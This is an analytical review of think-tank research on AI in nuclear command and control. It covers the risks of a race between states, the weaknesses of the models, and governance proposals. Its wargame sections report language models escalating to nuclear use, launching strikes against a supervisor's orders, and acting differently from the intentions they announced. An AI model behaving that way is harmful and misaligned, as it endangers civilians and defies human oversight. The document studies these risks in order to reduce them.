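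The Arms Control Association similarly warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI across the wider system may give leaders false confidence in their information.

### Why states might race despite the risks

The study's central argument is that governments may not act cautiously even when they know the dangers of AI. All five recognise that AI can mislead people through poor data, bias or cyberattack. Each also fears that a rival will adopt advanced models first and gain an advantage in a crisis. Waiting for proof that the models are reliable then looks risky, because no government knows whether its rivals are waiting too. If one state speeds up, the others have more reason to do the same, and models are tested less thoroughly.

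The national reviews contain good evidence of this fear. A French military document warns of a "major operational downgrade" if France fails to gain the advantages of AI. Russian analysts consider investment necessary to compete with better-funded countries, and British policy is that the country must not give adversaries a vital advantage. One Chinese text describes almost the same process as Saltini, in which an arms race forces countries to deploy unsafe AI.

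Most of these statements concern military AI in general, and Saltini infers from them that AI could also spread to nuclear command. She cautiously writes that states "might" be drawn into a race, and notes that some experts expect nuclear forces to move more slowly than other parts of the military. SIPRI's *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* supports that expectation by describing technical and logistical obstacles, including unreliable output.

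Another reason to expect a slower race at the centre of the system is that rushing an unreliable warning system into service may start a nuclear war by mistake, whereas a state that rushes an unreliable drone may lose only the drone. Leaders therefore have a strong interest in waiting, whatever their rivals do. The pressure to hurry is probably greater in surveillance and planning software, where a single failure seems less serious. The five states have also discussed these supporting systems least, although their output can still reach a leader in a crisis.

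### How much the study can prove

The executive summary goes too far in saying that the project "established" how nuclear-weapon states are using AI and seeking to use it. Saltini writes elsewhere that governments publish little, that much of what outsiders know about China comes from indirect hints, and that analysts have to interpret scattered remarks by Russian officials. The study is good evidence of what experts in five countries were discussing in 2023, but it cannot show which software their armed forces had installed.

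The pool of experts was small, with one or two authors covering each country. Saltini was responsible for the British review, the American research and the final synthesis. She does not say whether serving officials took part in the workshops, so readers cannot judge how close the Russian and Chinese participants were to their governments. Confidentiality may have encouraged people to speak freely, but it prevents readers from checking whether a claimed agreement included everyone.

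The study is also only partly independent of SIPRI. Two SIPRI researchers wrote the Chinese review, and Saltini repeatedly cites SIPRI's 2020 report. She also thanks Wilfred Wan, who later worked with Su on SIPRI's governance study. When the two institutes agree, they are sometimes drawing on the same people and documents.

The State Department bureau that paid for the project also funded the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), which Saltini uses to explain how nuclear command works. American policy already favoured human control, so the bureau had an interest in showing that others should accept it too. Awkwardly, the United States was also the only country without a separate national review. But Saltini recommended a moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command, which would have restricted the United States as well.

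### Which findings still hold

The agreement on human decisions has held up best. Saltini, Su, Fayet and Shakirov, who wrote the study, discussed it in March 2024 at an event co-hosted by the VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna. The centre's report *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024) says they all stated that the five states reject fully automated nuclear systems but interpret "human-in-the-loop" differently. They were restating their earlier finding rather than testing it again.

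Firmer evidence came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The finding that China had no official position on this is therefore out of date. The agreement did not rule out other uses of AI, and the Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese experts still see opportunities for AI in nuclear command. In May 2026, Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* again listed nuclear command, decision-making and autonomous nuclear weapons among the subjects of Chinese interest.

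The contrast between American clarity and Chinese ambiguity has also weakened. SIPRI (2026) found that China, India and the United States all lacked official clarity about AI in their nuclear postures and norms, and it had to rely partly on technical, media and industry reports to compare the three. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that the modernisation of American nuclear command is making the question of how to integrate AI more pressing.

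Fayet told the Vienna audience that interest in AI and nuclear weapons was growing in France, and mentioned a conference on using AI for detection and risk assessment. Saltini based her predictions on France keeping its nuclear force to the minimum it considered necessary. But in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced plans to enlarge the arsenal and use it to strengthen the security of other European states, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

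Her account of Russian doctrine predates the November 2024 revision, which added drone attacks to the possible grounds for nuclear use. Shakirov's review had already noted Russian fears that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces or their command systems. Ukraine's drone strikes on radars and bomber bases have since made those fears more concrete.

The warning about a race remains plausible but unproven. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* said that AI was being integrated without the safety frameworks needed to manage it. This supports Saltini's concern about adopting AI too early. To show that fear of rivals caused the integration, researchers would need evidence of why governments approved particular systems, which governments rarely publish.

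## The European Leadership Network on generative AI in nuclear decisions

In her 2023 report, Saltini argued that large language models and similar deep-learning systems did not work reliably and, in their existing form, were largely unfit to make or support critical nuclear decisions. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, made the case more fully for an EU-funded seminar. The ELN also published this brief, with a note that the institution holds no formal policy positions and that the views are Saltini's own.

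She was responding to existing military interest in AI. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, said AI would improve nuclear command by automating data collection and sharing, with a human still in the loop. He also wanted research into how failures of AI models might cascade.

### The argument, premise by premise

Language models generate false statements that can read as fluently as true ones. Engineers call this hallucination, and Saltini stresses that it can happen even when nothing has malfunctioned. Image-recognition models can also hallucinate, by detecting an object that is not there. In a warning system, one such output could misidentify a natural phenomenon as a missile.

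An officer could not easily check such an output because deep-learning models are opaque. The largest models have up to trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Saltini wrote in 2025 that engineers could make a large model interpretable only by giving up some performance, which is true of models designed to be simple enough to follow. Researchers can also study a finished model without reducing its performance, but she notes that they understand only limited aspects of how these models work.

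The models are also open to attack by methods that Saltini described in her 2024 study of cyber weaknesses. Her brief adds that the defences are inadequate.

Models may also pursue goals their users did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Saltini cites a simulation in which a model moved towards nuclear war and gave as its reason that it wanted peace in the world. She concedes in a footnote that further training could probably remove this behaviour, though nobody could be sure how the model would then act in unfamiliar situations.

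The last premise, which SIPRI's researchers share, is that almost no data exists on nuclear crises. Developers would have to rely on synthetic data, meaning invented scenarios that carry their designers' assumptions. The historical record is also one-sided. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), who studies strategy at King's College London, points out that every crisis between great powers since 1945 has ended without nuclear use, and suggests that the norm against using nuclear weapons may therefore be more fragile than it looks.

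The shortage affects testing as much as training. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below p, where:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

Testers would need to see a model read about 3,000 crises in a row without a mistake to show that it misreads fewer than one in 1,000. Simulations can supply that many, but they are useful only if they resemble real crises, and nobody can confirm that they do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make catastrophically escalatory decisions.

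The premises reinforce one another. Officers could cope with occasional fabrications if they could follow the model's reasoning, or if a long record showed how often it was wrong. Saltini leaves room for some AI in nuclear forces, since a faulty tool for choosing communication routes would do limited harm. Her rule is that a failure of AI must never have catastrophic consequences. A model that interprets warnings or proposes strikes could meet that rule only if something else reliably caught its errors.

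### Why approving the order is not enough

Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that an error can spread through a complex system undetected, even if a government ensures that a person always makes the final decision. If a model summarised 40 intelligence reports for a president, the president could question any claim in the summary but not a report that the model left out.

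Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms of automation bias that fit this example. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong guidance, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Requiring a president to approve the final order gives some protection against errors of commission but very little against errors of omission.

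Human staff have always filtered what leaders see, and also leave things out. But a leader can ask an aide to explain, and aides in different agencies tend to make different mistakes unless they all rely on the same AI model.

Saltini and Pan propose a method from the regulation of nuclear power stations, where engineers map each sequence of failures that could cause an accident and estimate its probability. Their example begins with a model that generates false threat data. Redundant systems may correct the data automatically, or officers may check it against the original source. If both safeguards fail, the false threat moves up the chain and staff draw up strike recommendations. Saltini and Pan suggest one in 10 million a year as a possible limit for the risk of accidental launch. The table applies their method to made-up figures.

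| Step | Officers check the sensor data | Officers check the model's own summary |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a threat | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| Redundant systems miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Officers miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| The president orders a strike | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Risk of a mistaken launch | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 20,000 a year |

A person approves the strike in both columns, but the risk is 500 times higher in the second. Most of the safety comes from independent checks earlier in the chain. Nobody has reliable figures for these steps, and Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence.

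Trained officers may do better than the second column suggests. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than a comparable group of 702 members of the public in nine countries. The researchers think military education and exposure to AI may explain this but cannot prove it. The cadets were also taking a survey and did not face the stress of a possible attack.

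### War games with models as leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulation that Saltini cites. Eight copies of the same language model each governed an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ran from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three situations (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

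All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In some runs, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn. Most models rarely launched nuclear strikes. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did, and strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions. For GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, the figure was about 7 per cent. GPT-4-Base also gave some of the most alarming explanations, although Rivera and colleagues did not consider it representative of deployed models. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed how differently models could behave.

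Payne's simulation used much more capable models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

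GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with circumstances. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games, in which it seldom used nuclear weapons, but won six of the eight games with a deadline. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game with a deadline. Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the different scenarios.

GPT-5.2 also reached all-out nuclear war twice. Payne writes in some footnotes that it chose this outcome, but his results show that both times it chose a lower step, which a rule simulating accidents then raised to all-out war. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

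The rules favoured escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect who won, so refusing to make concessions was often good play. The games show that safety training did not stop these models from using nuclear weapons when the rules rewarded it, but they are poor evidence of how often the same models would recommend a strike in a war that could destroy their users' cities.

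### From leader to adviser

A simulated leader's choice takes effect at once, whereas an officer can reject a tool's advice. Rivera and colleagues note that this difference shrinks if people carry out the advice with little thought. War games can reveal a model's tendencies, such as what leads it to escalate and how much a deadline affects it, but not how often officers would follow its advice. They also leave out sorting and summarising information, which an advisory tool would do most.

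In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Depending on the model, 8 to 22 per cent of answers recommended threatening to use them.

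The advice was often unstable. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. This is partly because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows random variation. An armed force could turn that setting down, which would make the answers more repeatable without improving them. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

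The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference could reflect bias or real differences in doctrine. The scenarios have no correct answers, and no human experts answered the same questions, so the study cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than people. People may not be very restrained either, given that almost a third of the Americans in Slovic and Lin's survey supported a nuclear strike on a city.

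The language a model works in can change its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in a board game where launching guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a further test, Touchent told the model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, 93 per cent of runs led to a launch when the model reasoned in English, compared with 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. Four other models recommended launching at least 83 per cent of the time in every language and situation.

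Touchent used a game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Because of the game format, and because the prompts did not mention civilians, the launch rates are weak evidence of what the models would advise in a real crisis. The gap between languages is more worrying, because the military situation was the same in each language and an ordinary user would not expect the language to matter.

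Users can also push a model towards restraint. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a reply to Rivera and colleagues, demonstrates two simple interventions that change how far a model escalates. It also rightly notes that some escalation is desirable in a real conflict. But if a small change can make a model escalate less, another could make it escalate more, and a frightened staff officer might make that change without realising it.

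### Which premises still hold in late 2026

Newer models have replaced all the models used in the experiments, and those of late 2026 are far more capable and reliable than the ones Saltini discussed. She expected progress to solve some of the problems and create others.

Her premise about invented output has weakened the most. Models now invent material less often, and a second program can check a summary against its sources. A blanket claim that AI is unreliable is out of date for routine summarising. But the remaining errors may be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

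The models' opacity has changed less. Models can now write out detailed reasoning, and Payne collected about 780,000 words of it. Readers can spot bad logic in this reasoning, but it may not be what produced the answer. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 correctly described how opponents were exploiting its restraint but did not change how it played.

Better models could help defenders find weaknesses, but they do not necessarily reduce the danger from attackers. Attackers have access to them too, and officers have more reason to trust a better system, even one that someone may have corrupted.

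More capable models generally follow instructions better, but this solves only part of the alignment problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk. Even a perfectly obedient model would need to know what its users wanted, which could be hard to tell if leaders want to appear more willing to use nuclear weapons than they are.

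Of Saltini's objections, the scarcity of crisis data depends least on how capable the models are. A better model may reason well from history and theory without thousands of examples, as a good strategist does, but testers would still have no real crises against which to check its judgement. This problem and people's tendency to trust accurate machines too much are now the strongest parts of Saltini's case.

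### The case for using AI

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI is not going to start a nuclear war any time soon. Saltini could largely agree, since her main concern is that people will act on a machine's mistake. She also accepts that AI can help gather and sort intelligence. As the volume of sensor data grows, software could help officers vet possible launches faster, spot preparations in satellite images and distinguish between kinds of attack. She expects the greatest benefit in narrow tasks with human oversight and a backup system.

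She also thinks hallucinations could be useful in training officers, because strange scenarios could prepare them for surprises. This argument is less convincing, because officers can also learn the wrong lesson from an unrealistic scenario.

Saltini and Pan leave more room for advanced models than Saltini's 2023 report did. They criticise rules that exclude certain types of frontier AI, because these rules do not evolve with the technology and may not make an accidental launch less likely. They would instead judge the whole system by its measured safety. By that standard, a government could use a language model if it proved safer than the alternative, though the lack of crisis data would make this very hard to prove.

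*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends using AI to strengthen human oversight. For instance, a program could compare an AI-written summary with the original reports and list what the summary omitted. This would address the errors that a president cannot see, provided that the checking program did not tend to miss the same things as the program that wrote the summary.

AI could also challenge a leader's assumptions. In the ELN's exercises, leaders seemed more willing to trust AI when it agreed with them. A tool told to argue against the prevailing view would at least make them consider another explanation. It could be useful even when wrong, as long as it prompted people to check.

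One of Payne's games shows what such a tool might offer. Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a planned first strike, and it chose to de-escalate. In another game, it recognised a similar spiral but still launched an expanded nuclear campaign. The same model could therefore be useful for raising doubts even if it would be dangerous to let it choose a response. Leaders might also learn to ignore a tool that always objects, or its objections might lead them to dismiss a real warning.

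## What the two institutes propose governments should do

Governments that promise human control of nuclear weapons have not agreed which actions a person must control. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan describe this problem in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (SIPRI, March 2025). They found no governance framework devoted to AI in nuclear forces, and the few official documents that mentioned the subject focused mainly on keeping a human in the loop. In their October report, Su and colleagues added that a promise of human control may not be a meaningful safeguard unless governments define it in practical terms, hold someone accountable and set technical benchmarks.

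According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), Washington specialists at a 30-person workshop also noted that four of the five recognised nuclear powers had backed statements on human control, but that nobody had agreed what the statements meant in practice.

### Testing the terms on three machines

Official commitments to human control differ in scope. American nuclear policy requires a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision, which should include much of the warning and planning before it. The wording Biden and Xi chose, "the decision to use nuclear weapons", covers only the last step.

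For conventional weapons, the United States asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Supporters of this wording argue that "in the loop" misleadingly suggests a person guiding a weapon from launch to impact, which is rarely possible. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has rejected any discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement". Karakayev, the commander of its missile forces, said in December 2024 that replacing people in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the technology was not ready. His view could therefore change as the technology improves.

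A 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons describes control more concretely by listing what states think operators need: enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the ability to exercise judgement, limit the weapon's tasks and targets, change its mission and switch it off. The table uses that list to define "human control" and applies the three terms to three invented machines.

| Machine | Human in the loop: a person approves the action | Human control: a person can limit and stop the system | Human judgement: a person weighs the decision |
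|---|---|---|---|
| Warning filter | Yes for alarms, no for the signals it discards | Only if officers can see raw data and change the settings | Yes, but using information the software selected |
| Target-selection aid | Yes, if a planner approves each target | Only if planners can set limits and change the list | Only if they have time and can see the reasons |
| Autonomous nuclear delivery vehicle | Yes at launch, no afterwards | Not once the vehicle loses its link | Only if a person chose the target and the time |

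A warning filter would read radar and satellite data and show an officer only the signals it rates as possible missiles. This would be a modest step because, as Agahi notes, existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches. Keeping an officer in the loop to confirm every alarm would not catch an attack whose signals the filter had discarded, and asking the officer to approve every discarded signal would make the filter pointless. The better safeguard is to give officers control over the filter, so that they can change its threshold, check a sample of what it rejects and go back to the raw data.

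Participants in the Washington workshop counted early warning among the lower-risk uses of AI because the United States uses rule-based software there to combine data. They saw more risk in surveillance and communications once they considered generative AI. The filter's risk probably also depends on the type of software, so it could change when engineers replace that software, even if the officer's job and the wording of the pledge stay the same.

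They rated targeting and planning as riskier. In the United States, military commands nominate, vet and select nuclear targets, and the defence secretary approves the plans, long before a president has to choose one. Software could take over the nominating and vetting while every formal approval stayed in place. If it produced a list of 300 targets, planners might spend weeks on the list in peacetime. In a war, with ten minutes, they would still be in the loop but would have only two seconds per target, too little time to exercise judgement.

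The third machine is an underwater drone like Poseidon, which a leader sends to sea with a nuclear warhead. Neither the drone nor a ballistic missile can be called back, but the decision to launch controls less of what the drone does, because the machine settles more afterwards. The missile lands within about half an hour on a target that someone has chosen. The drone might arrive days later, after a ceasefire, or pick one of several harbours by itself.

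A useful pledge would therefore have to specify the action, the information a person must have, the time available and the power to stop. Nikita Gryazin proposes a partial version in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). Decision-makers should at least know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. These conditions would rule out two-second approvals. They would do less about the filter, because leaders cannot challenge an assessment they never receive. The conditions also do not address what a drone does after launch.

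Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, argued in September 2026 that the most consequential risks may come from AI changing what commanders believe to be true, rather than from giving it authority over weapons. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he distinguishes command and control (the exercise of authority) from the hardware and software that make it possible. A pledge about authority does not cover most of that hardware and software.

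### A wider pledge and the fear of legitimising nuclear use

In their March paper, Su and colleagues proposed a two-tier approach. All nine nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control of nuclear decisions, then add limits for particular systems and update them as the technology changed. The idea resembles the two-tier treaty that some states want for autonomous weapons. Saltini had proposed something similar in her review of British thinking. She suggested a joint pledge by the five recognised nuclear powers, followed by practical norms for the safe use of AI in nuclear command.

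Some non-nuclear states object to the pledge to keep humans in control. Their officials have said in closed meetings that it may legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped the sentence from a 2023 declaration on military AI because of this concern. Governments that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons reject any decision to use them, so it is hard for them to sign a text describing how that decision should be made. The International Committee of the Red Cross has said it is "extremely doubtful" that anyone could ever use nuclear weapons in accordance with the law of war.

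A government that supports disarmament may doubt the value of practical risk reduction, because nuclear-armed states could point to safer command systems as a reason to keep their weapons. One reply is to add a sentence reaffirming nuclear disarmament, as a later summit text did. Gryazin also argues that risk reduction is an immediate way to lower the danger while disarmament talks are blocked, not a substitute for them, though such a government may still be unconvinced.

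States could also write the rule as a prohibition, such as "No machine may decide to launch", which does not imply that a person may. This wording would answer much of the objection, but it would be harder to extend to the filter, where a useful rule has to describe what people should be able to do.

### Talks about one function at a time

For the second tier, Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states meet in pairs or larger groups and identify the features of AI systems they find destabilising. The states would then consider how each risk might arise in each function of nuclear command and how to reduce it. Opacity, for example, could be dangerous in a program that recommends targets but tolerable in one that schedules repairs. The March paper describes the intended result as red lines for particular command or delivery systems, along with coordinated national rules for related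 equipment such as missile defences and underwater surveillance.

The researchers chose this piecemeal method because AI has many uses. A limit on a model's technical characteristics may soon become outdated, and a rule for command software may not suit early-warning systems. Militaries can also adapt civilian models. In 2024 the Chinese military modified a publicly available language model from the American company Meta for intelligence analysis and decision support.

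The main obstacle is that states want the advantages AI may bring, and those that feel weaker may accept more risk to get them. The talks could also reveal a government's weak points if it explains which of its rival's systems it fears most.

Su and colleagues answer that talks can begin with accidents and misunderstandings, because states can reduce these without changing their forces or strategies. Academics and former officials could meet first, and a UN study could collect governments' views. Starting there makes agreement more likely but leaves out the uses that worry rivals most. A state that wants AI to find an enemy's mobile missiles wants to threaten those missiles, so a promise to avoid misunderstandings would not help.

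In March the researchers thought that a separate forum for talks on AI and nuclear weapons could be valuable. By October they considered this unrealistic, given the distrust between governments, and preferred existing forums. These include the REAIM summits on military AI and an informal American-led disarmament initiative called CEND, which has members from inside and outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

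### Reviews and safety standards at home

A government can conduct a fail-safe review on its own, looking for ways in which someone could use its nuclear weapons by mistake or without authority. The United States conducted one in 2022. SIPRI's researchers want any such review to cover failures of AI models and threats to information security. Gryazin also wants reviewers to check whether anyone could corrupt a system's data or output, whether it is clear who is responsible, and whether people can override automated steps. He wants states to repeat the reviews as technology changes. An old review of the warning filter, for example, would be of little use after engineers had retrained the software.

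Safety standards would apply between reviews. Su and colleagues suggest that regulators could follow the model of the EU's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on riskier systems, in secret programmes and in contracts with suppliers. The Act itself exempts systems used solely for military purposes. States could first standardise how they test AI for uses relevant to nuclear decisions, including through simulated attacks. Close allies could do this together and later exchange results, perhaps through a security partnership such as AUKUS, which links Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

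The October report also suggests a shutdown mechanism, an idea taken from promises that technology companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. It would suit a planning tool, which staff can do without for a day. Switching off a warning system in a crisis could leave a country unable to detect an attack, so officers would need a working backup. An enemy who learned to trigger the shutdown could also use it in an attack.

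The obvious criticism is that each government would be assessing itself. In civil nuclear power, the International Atomic Energy Agency sets safety standards and organises peer reviews. The March paper explains that this is hard to copy for weapons because states have promised not to spread nuclear weapons knowledge and keep their command systems secret. But outside verification matters less here than it does for a treaty, because a government that finds a fault in its own warning system is safer even if its rival has lied about checking for faults.

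A review could also conclude that AI is the wrong tool. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing each proposed use with alternatives, because a government that wants more time for decisions might get it more safely by changing its doctrine or organisation.

### A ban on autonomous nuclear weapons

SIPRI's most far-reaching proposal is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. Su and colleagues present it as an achievable early goal because experts believe no such system is in operation. States would give up a future option, which is usually easier than scrapping weapons they have already paid for. In 2023, members of the US Congress proposed a narrower national version, a bill to bar federal spending on using an autonomous weapon system to launch a nuclear weapon.

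The ban would need a careful definition. Every ballistic missile flies to its target without human control, so a ban on all autonomy would cover most of the world's nuclear forces. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would be narrower, but it might miss a drone that travels for days towards a harbour someone picked before it left. This narrower ban might or might not cover Poseidon, depending on software that outsiders have not seen.

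Su and colleagues say the ban might have to include every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Otherwise a state could develop an autonomous bomber, call it conventional and arm it with nuclear weapons later. Widening the ban would close this large loophole but make the ban much less attractive, because it would also restrict the autonomous aircraft that air forces want for conventional wars.

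Verification is the most serious difficulty, as it was for the ban on automated command that SIPRI considered in 2020. Inspectors would have to establish whether a weapon uses AI and how much the AI influenced a particular action. The March paper calls the access they would need "practically impossible", even among cooperating states. A government could also comply during an inspection and install different software afterwards.

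SIPRI proposes that governments start with confidence-building measures, such as national statements on how they use AI, and turn them into formal commitments later. Such statements cannot prove compliance, but they give officials, legislators and allies something to hold a government to, and a leak or a recovered drone could later show that it had lied. A ban on nuclear weapons that pick their own targets also serves governments' own interests more than most arms control does, because such weapons endanger the countries that own them.

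### Rules of behaviour and hotlines

States could avoid part of the verification problem by regulating what machines do instead of what software they contain. Su and colleagues' model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the Soviet Union and the United States. It required the two navies to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. It also provided for regular meetings to discuss incidents, but did not limit the number or type of ships. A 1989 agreement covered other dangerous military activities.

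A version for AI could set the distance that uncrewed vessels must keep from other navies' ships and require states to announce exercises involving uncrewed vessels. It could also require a government to report quickly when it loses control of a drone. That rule would have helped in the Murmansk scenario in SIPRI's 2020 report, where an American ally does not report a lost drone.

A ship's crew can see whether a drone comes too close, whatever software is steering it. Rules on safe distances would work less well underwater, where Su and colleagues most want to reduce dangerous encounters, because a submarine that complained about a drone would reveal its own position. Navies will also want to keep following submarines, and no such rule would make China comfortable with American, Australian and British plans to track Chinese submarines with AI. The most promising place to start may be on or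 near the surface, where China, France, Russia and the United States already accept a voluntary code for unplanned encounters.

Hotlines would help governments explain incidents that the rules failed to prevent. Moscow and Washington set one up in 1963, and a 2013 agreement added a link for cyber incidents. SIPRI's researchers suggest similar links for operations involving AI, particularly between India and Pakistan. Gryazin proposes adding AI incidents to existing crisis procedures and testing the hotlines regularly.

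A hotline can help with slower events, such as a missing drone or a fake video, but not when a missile is seconds away, as Pakistan's government said was the case near Rawalpindi in May 2025. Because a convincing deepfake could impersonate a caller, the hotline would need a secure way to prove who is speaking.

### Companies in the room

Governments that want technical standards will need advice from the companies that build the models. In SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture*, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun warn that this advice can turn into undue influence over the rules. The essay came out on 26 November 2026, as governments prepared for UN discussions on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. The 2026 REAIM summit had urged states to strengthen their links with industry.

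States insist that decisions on governance remain theirs alone, but Blanchard and Bruun argue that formal control does not guarantee independent decisions. They want states to have "informed authority", which includes setting the terms on which companies take part.

A company that sells software for summarising intelligence might propose a safety test that counts false statements, and its own product might do well. The test would ignore reports that the summary leaves out, though these omissions could matter more to a president than false statements. Even if nobody has lied, officials without their own engineers may adopt the test because it is the only one available.

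If governments kept companies out, they would be writing rules for models they did not understand. The danger of one-sided advice is probably greater in nuclear matters than in other military fields, because secrecy keeps most independent experts away while contractors who work on the systems have access. Officials may therefore hear from suppliers and few critics.

### A moratorium and risk thresholds

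The ELN made its most restrictive proposal in 2023, in Saltini's study of the five nuclear powers. She recommended a moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command, under which states would keep such systems out of the most sensitive functions without committing to a permanent ban. The ELN said unofficial talks should cover technical subjects at the same time, including practical ways to assure human oversight.

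The pause faces the same two objections as SIPRI's ban. No government could check that its rivals had stopped, and Saltini's study found that each of the five states fears falling behind. These objections reinforce each other, because a government that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to cheat as well. The best reply is that states already have strong reasons for caution at the centre of nuclear command, so a pause would be most stable there and least stable in surveillance and planning.

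Governments would also have to decide what counts as high-risk. In her 2025 brief, Saltini argues for assessing each application by the model's technical strengths and weaknesses, its role in or near nuclear command, and the amount of human control and backup around it, rather than by the type of software alone.

Her example is an image-recognition model that nobody can fully explain. The risk is high if the model feeds an early-warning system without backup and is prone to hallucination and vulnerable to cyberattack. The model could be beneficial if engineers have largely dealt with those two weaknesses and it works alongside another system. Researchers would use such assessments to trace how failures might lead to escalation, sort applications by risk and propose thresholds, which the five powers could then negotiate.

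The method suits the warning filter because it takes account of what else the officer can see. But it requires information about nuclear command, most of which is secret. Saltini replies that researchers can still compare how different kinds of model might behave in different functions. Such comparisons could produce a ranking useful to outsiders, though only governments could place their own systems in it.

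### What the EU and the Non-Proliferation Treaty could do

In 2025, Saltini recommended that the European Union fund research on high-risk uses of AI and create a task force on AI and nuclear risk to prepare for the next REAIM summit. She also suggested that it push for AI to be on the agenda of the Non-Proliferation Treaty by submitting a working paper for the treaty's 2026 review conference and holding events alongside the official meetings.

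The EU has experience of regulating AI and can fund research that no nuclear-armed government would. But it has no authority over any country's nuclear command, and France is its only nuclear-armed member. Saltini accepts that the critical step is to persuade the nuclear-armed states themselves to recognise the risks.

The treaty includes most of the world's governments, so it would give non-nuclear states a voice, which Saltini insists they should have. But it leaves out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, and the March SIPRI paper warns that the five recognised powers may resist limits that do not bind those four. The treaty's members also need consensus to adopt a final document, and the 2026 conference ended without adopting one.

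Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful about agreements outside the old treaties. It suggests that AI in nuclear forces may offer more room for cooperation than other AI or nuclear weapons issues, and has started a project to find measures that both China and the United States could accept.

### The Rome Declaration and Firebreaks

On 16 July 2026, more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and policy experts met in Rome and adopted the Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, had inspired the meeting. Diaz-Maurin (2026) reports in *AI for peace* that the assembly believed human control over existential decisions was eroding rapidly and urged leaders to halt the nuclear and AI arms races.

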